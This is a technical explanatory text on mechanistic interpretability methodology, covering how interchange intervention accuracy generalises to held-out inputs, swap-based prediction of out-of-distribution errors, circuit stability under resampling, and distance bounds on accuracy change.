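RAVEL's test cities come from the same list as its training cities, so even a perfect score applies only to cities and prompts of that kind. Testing whether a site also works with other wording, currencies or languages requires inputs from a different process, called a held-out input distribution. A 2023 study ran several such tests on a general-purpose language model, and accuracy hardly fell in most of them. But accuracy on one set of inputs doesn't mathematically limit accuracy on a set that shares no inputs with it, so any prediction about further changes requires another assumption.

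### The price task and its accuracy maps

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model that follows instructions. Their prompt told the model to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. Alpaca answered 85% of these prompts correctly when the two amounts were 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart. The researchers left out narrower and wider ranges because the model made too many errors on them, so their population of inputs was already narrower than price comparisons in general.

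They tested four algorithms. The first stores whether the price is above the lower bound, and the second also stores whether it is below the upper bound. The third stores the midpoint of the bracket, and the fourth stores the bracket itself. For each algorithm, they trained sites in seven layers at every token from the price to the end of the prompt, using a version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace. This gave an IIA for each combination of layer and token.

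The highest accuracies on the four maps were 0.90, 0.86, 0.70 and 0.72. Random rotations scored about 0.50 for the first two algorithms and 0.60 for the others. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the price against each bound separately. All these scores are probably a little too high, because each is the maximum over many sites and comes from the best of three training runs.

The researchers then changed the inputs and drew the maps again:

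| Test inputs | Alpaca's own accuracy | Highest IIA on the map | Correlation with the original map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts, both bounds | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Only examples Alpaca gets right | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Only examples Alpaca gets wrong | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated sentence added in front | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| "True" or "False" instead of yes or no | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
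| Lower bound only, bracket used in training | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Lower bound only, new bracket | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The unrelated sentences came from the language model GPT-4 and included "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights."

The last row is the most informative. The researchers trained the sites on prompts with a single bracket, 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, where "above the lower bound" and "above 5.49" are true of the same prices, so no swap could show which of the two a site holds. With the new bracket, 2.51 to 5.51 dollars, the two differ for a price such as 4.00. A site that held only "above 5.49" should have lost its control over the answer, but accuracy stayed at 0.95.

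However, a high score is easier to get with the second bracket, because fewer swaps should change the answer. If prices are uniform between 0.00 and 9.99 and pairs are random, an inert site in a network that makes no errors would score 0.59 with the first bracket and 0.74 with the second. If all the failures occurred on pairs where the swap should change the answer, accuracy on those pairs would be about 0.85 with the first bracket and 0.81 with the second.

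Testing on changed inputs can also reveal that a site fits by accident. Wu and colleagues trained sites in the first layer of a network with the same design but random weights, which could not do the task. Some of these sites reached accuracies of up to 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the more common answer. The sites made the network output yes or no but not distinguish between the two. Their accuracy fell to 0% on every test with changed inputs.

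### A high correlation between maps

The correlations in the table compare the pattern of high and low accuracies on two maps. Adding the same amount to every value on a map, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, does not change the correlation. If each site's margin over 0.50 halved on new inputs, the best site's accuracy would fall from 0.86 to 0.68, but the correlation between the maps would still be exactly 1.

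Conversely, two tests can have the same highest accuracy but different correlations. The added sentences and the change to "True" or "False" both gave a highest accuracy of 0.83, but the correlation was 0.99 for the added sentences and 0.87 for the change to "True" or "False". The lower correlation comes partly from the top three layers at the last token, where the network has probably begun to form the word it will output. Without these sites, the correlation rises to 0.92. The correlation is therefore evidence about where the variables are in the network, and accuracy is evidence about how often swapping them works.

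The highest accuracy on each map may come from a different site, so claiming that a particular site still works on new inputs requires that site's accuracy on both sets of inputs. Even then, a drop from 0.86 to 0.83 would be less than two standard errors of the difference if each figure came from 1,000 independent pairs.

### Keeping only the inputs that the network answers correctly

Keeping only correctly answered inputs, as the MQNLI study did, is reasonable if the aim is to explain how the network succeeds, but its effect on the score depends on the pairs it removes. If Alpaca is right on 85% of inputs and base and source are independent, it answers both correctly in 0.85² = 72% of pairs, exactly one correctly in 25.5%, and neither in about 2%. The accuracy over all pairs is then

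IIA = 0.7225 · (both right) + 0.255 · (one right) + 0.0225 · (neither right).

Given an accuracy of 0.88 on pairs where Alpaca answers both inputs correctly, accuracy over all pairs could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.91. If the published figures of 0.86, 0.88 and 0.71 all described the same site, and the 0.71 described pairs with two wrong answers, accuracy on pairs with one right and one wrong answer would be about 0.82. Filtering out pairs with wrong answers would then have made little difference. Filtering matters far more for a network that makes many errors, and it can remove a whole type of input, such as prices close to a bound, if the errors are concentrated there.

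The 0.71 on wrong examples should be compared with the score of an inert site, where the swap has no effect. Such a site leaves Alpaca's wrong answer in place. With only two possible answers, that wrong answer matches the prediction whenever the swap should change the answer, so the inert site's score is the share of impactful pairs. Wu and colleagues instead compare 0.71 with Alpaca's accuracy of 0 on the same examples, and suggest that the model uses the same mechanism but narrowly misses the right answer. If about half the pairs are impactful, 0.71 is still evidence of a working variable, but much weaker evidence than the comparison with 0 suggests.

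The filter also requires knowing the right answers. We usually don't know them for new inputs in ordinary use, so we can't tell whether a result for correctly answered prompts applies to a given input.

### Predicting which new inputs the model gets wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, use swaps to estimate whether a model's answer to an unfamiliar input is right. In the simplest case, where one variable determines the answer, their main method works as follows:

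1. Train a site on familiar inputs that the model answers correctly. Here the researchers drew 10,000 pairs at random from a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 inputs.
2. Run the model on the new input and record its answer.
3. Use the new input as the source for swaps into several familiar base inputs.
4. Calculate how often the swaps produce the answer recorded in step 2. The lower this share, the more likely it is that the answer was wrong.

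The share in step 4 is the new input's success rate as a source, the quantity that the MQNLI calculations used to measure source effects. Computing it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Huang and colleagues assume that a model which solves a task probably does so by a systematic mechanism, and that if the same mechanism operates on a new input, the model's answer is probably right.

The experiments mainly used the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks: the price task, indirect object identification, naming the countries of cities from RAVEL, answering multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and following an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. For each task, the researchers chose two changes to the inputs that lowered the model's accuracy without changing what it had to do. For example, replacing English names with those of Chinese poets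 lowered accuracy on indirect object identification from 98% to 83%.

They compared the method with two simpler ones. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer as a confidence score. The other trains a linear classifier on the model's internal state, using examples labelled right or wrong. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

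| Change to the inputs | Best confidence score | Classifier at the last token | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price task, other currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect objects, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| City countries, prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| City countries, other example cities | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
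| Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Swaps gave the best results in eight of the ten tests and raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. They had no such general advantage on familiar inputs, where the classifier scored 0.955 on the price task and swaps scored 0.907. The classifier's score fell to 0.627 when the currency changed, presumably because it had learned signs of error specific to the original prompts.

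A separate series of tests shows the same pattern. The prompt gave two example cities from one country before asking about a city elsewhere. The model was right 89% of the time with examples from Vietnam and 72% with examples from Suriname. Across seven example countries, the AUC of the best confidence score fell from 0.933 for Vietnam to 0.739 for Suriname, while the AUC for swaps stayed between 0.916 and 0.947.

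A held-out IIA is an average over pairs, so it can't identify the individual inputs on which the mechanism fails. Huang and colleagues score each new input separately and check the scores against whether the model answered correctly without a swap. This is a stronger test of whether the site matters to normal behaviour.

AUC can also separate sites that IIA ranks equally. Sites with higher IIA generally had higher AUC on familiar inputs, but not once IIA approached 1. Some early-layer sites had high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes their contents easily whether or not its final answer is right. The researchers therefore suggest choosing the site with the higher AUC when two have similar IIA.

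However, the method can give a high score even when the model has stored the wrong country for a city, because the swaps may reproduce the wrong answer.

AUC also doesn't reflect how often errors occur. Huang and colleagues tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but in the Harry Potter task with longer passages the model is right 96% of the time. Suppose a cut-off flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. In the balanced test, 89% of the flagged answers would be wrong. In 1,000 answers with the model's usual 96% accuracy, the cut-off would flag 32 of the 40 wrong answers and 96 of the 960 right ones, so only 25% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

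### Resampling and changing the distribution

The tests so far keep the site fixed and change the inputs. Another test is to repeat the whole search on other inputs and see whether it gives the same result. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for circuits, small sets of connections within a network that supposedly produce a behaviour, but their measure is not an IIA. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that results are hard to compare because words such as "mechanism" and "circuit" can refer to different quantities and interventions in different papers.

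To find a circuit, the researchers estimated the causal effect of each connection, averaged it over a dataset and kept the strongest connections. They repeated this with three kinds of datasets, for three tasks and three small language models. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in at least one.

| How the datasets differ | Mean overlap, all settings | Mean overlap, the five settings common to all |
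|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resamples of one dataset | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New datasets of the same general kind | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

The last column is the fairer comparison because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for one task, subject-verb agreement. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring a mean overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples before calling a circuit stable. Only one of their eight combinations of model and task met this threshold.

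Resampling and paraphrasing measure different things, so comparing their results does not show that a new distribution matters less than a new sample. Resampling estimates how much the result would vary with another sample of the same size from the same population, while paraphrasing tests whether the result depends on the population. Circuits from new datasets also vary because each dataset is a sample, so other things being equal, they should overlap no more than circuits from resamples of one dataset, at least approximately.

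On indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits from resamples gave a different output from the full model 66% of the time, and the circuits from new datasets only 15% of the time. The gap is so large that the datasets or the circuits probably differed in some other respect, such as size. To isolate the effect of paraphrasing, one would measure the overlap between circuits from two samples of original prompts, then the overlap between circuits from an original sample and a paraphrased sample of the same size. If the first overlap is 0.80, a second overlap of 0.79 would mean that paraphrasing has little effect, while 0.40 would mean that it has a large one.

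The same distinction applies to IIA. Resampling the test or training inputs can't show what IIA would be on a new template, because no resample contains one.

### How far accuracy can move

If one knows how much two pair distributions differ, one can limit the change in accuracy. The total variation distance between distributions P and Q is

d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(b, s) − Q(b, s)|,

where the sum runs over all pairs. This equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of pairs. For a fixed network, site and algorithm, the pairs on which the swap succeeds form such a set, and IIA is the probability of that set. Therefore

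|IIA(P) − IIA(Q)| ≤ d(P, Q).

Researchers more often know how the inputs have changed than how the pairs have. Suppose base and source are independent draws from one input distribution under P and from another under Q, and let δ be the distance between these input distributions. One can then draw an input from each distribution in a coordinated way, so that the two differ with probability only δ. Doing this separately for the base and the source gives two identical pairs with probability (1 − δ)², so

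d(P, Q) ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)² = 2δ − δ² ≤ 2δ.

*Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average* (2018), a paper on a model of disordered magnets, proves the last bound in this way for any number of independent draws. The distance between the pair distributions is also at least δ, as Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, points out. A distance of 0.05 between inputs thus allows accuracy to change by up to about 0.10. The table applies the bound to examples from above, treating the Alpaca scores as if each came from one fixed site:

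| Change in the inputs | δ | Largest possible change in IIA | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the 15% that Alpaca gets wrong | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Outer-group queries rise from 40% to 80% | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| New price bracket | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

In the second row, the accuracy within each group was known, so reweighting gave the exact change and the bound was unnecessary. In the third row, the two sets share no prompts, so the bound allows any change. The actual change was tiny, presumably because the site's success hardly depends on which bracket the prompt contains.

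The bound applies to true accuracies, so it doesn't account for sampling error. With 400 independent pairs and an observed accuracy of 0.90, the lower end of the confidence interval is 0.871. If δ is at most 0.05, a cautious lower limit for accuracy on the new distribution is 0.871 − 0.0975 ≈ 0.77.

δ is often unknown. Two samples of sentences from the same distribution will share few sentences or none, so counting matches can't show that two distributions are close. A classifier that tells the two kinds of input apart gives a lower bound on δ, which can indicate a large difference but can't rule one out. An upper bound usually requires knowing how the new inputs were produced, for example that at most 5% of them come from a different distribution.

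### What would justify a claim about untested inputs

Suppose a network passes all 6,561 tests of hierarchical equality with three shapes. A second network could contain the first plus an extra part that reverses the final answer whenever it detects a fourth shape, a circle. The extra part stays inactive on the original three shapes, even during swaps, so the two networks give the same result on all 6,561 pairs, but the second is wrong on every input with a circle.

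Testing on the original pairs can't show which of the two networks we have. With four shapes there are 256 inputs and 65,536 pairs, and the tested pairs are only 10% of these. If all pairs are weighted equally, the IIA could be anywhere from 0.10 to 1. A claim about circles therefore needs an assumption that makes the second network unlikely.

One candidate is a restriction on how the algorithm's variables may correspond to the network's state, since an unrestricted map can fit almost any algorithm to a network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves this, assuming mainly that the possible inputs can be listed one by one and that every layer maps different inputs to different states. The proof covers only states produced by actual inputs, so it gives no reason to expect the fit to extend to other states. Requiring a linear map excludes many artificial fits, but it doesn't exclude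 the circle detector, because the site and the map are the same in both networks.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that even with an unrestricted fit, a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, but they say that this need not explain much. They think a good explanation helps to predict behaviour in new cases. They imagine a child who can tell whether two shapes stand in the same relation as two facial expressions. If the child uses the general algorithm and can tell "up" from "down", the child should also manage the task with arrows. If the child can tell "up" from "down" but fails with arrows, the child's internal variable represented sameness only within a limited domain.

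They argue that such predictions work only if the site is a natural part of how the network operates, so that a new kind of input produces the right value there. They add that learning systems tend to find compact, general solutions and researchers tend to propose them, so a network and a proposed algorithm may well agree on new inputs. The network with a circle detector is more complicated than the one without it, and nothing in ordinary training on three shapes would favor the extra part.

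Simplicity can also favour an algorithm that gets the task wrong. The BERT model trained only on SNLI ignored "not" in MoNLI's examples. Ignoring "not" is simpler than reversing the answer when it appears, and the two algorithms agree on sentences without it. A researcher who tested only sentences without "not" and chose the simpler algorithm would have predicted the network's behaviour well, while one who expected it to reverse the answer would have been wrong. A prediction based on simplicity has to be about what the network learned, and the simplest solution to the training data may not be the intended one.

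Success on earlier changes also provides support. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that causally relevant sites often remain informative when the wording or language changes. But the researchers chose changes that made the model less accurate while keeping the task clear, so their ten tests are not a random sample of the changes that will occur in a model's inputs.

If a researcher can sample templates or domains at random from a defined population, each domain can serve as a cluster. Suppose a site scores 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.70 in five such domains, each with enough pairs to make the sampling error negligible. The average is 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.088. Assuming a roughly normal spread, the 95% interval for the average over all domains is

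0.85 ± 2.78 × 0.088/√5,

or 0.74 to 0.96. For a single new domain, the margin is 2.78 × 0.088 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 0.27, so its accuracy could plausibly be as low as 0.58. More pairs from the same five domains would not narrow either interval, and neither applies to a domain outside the population they came from.
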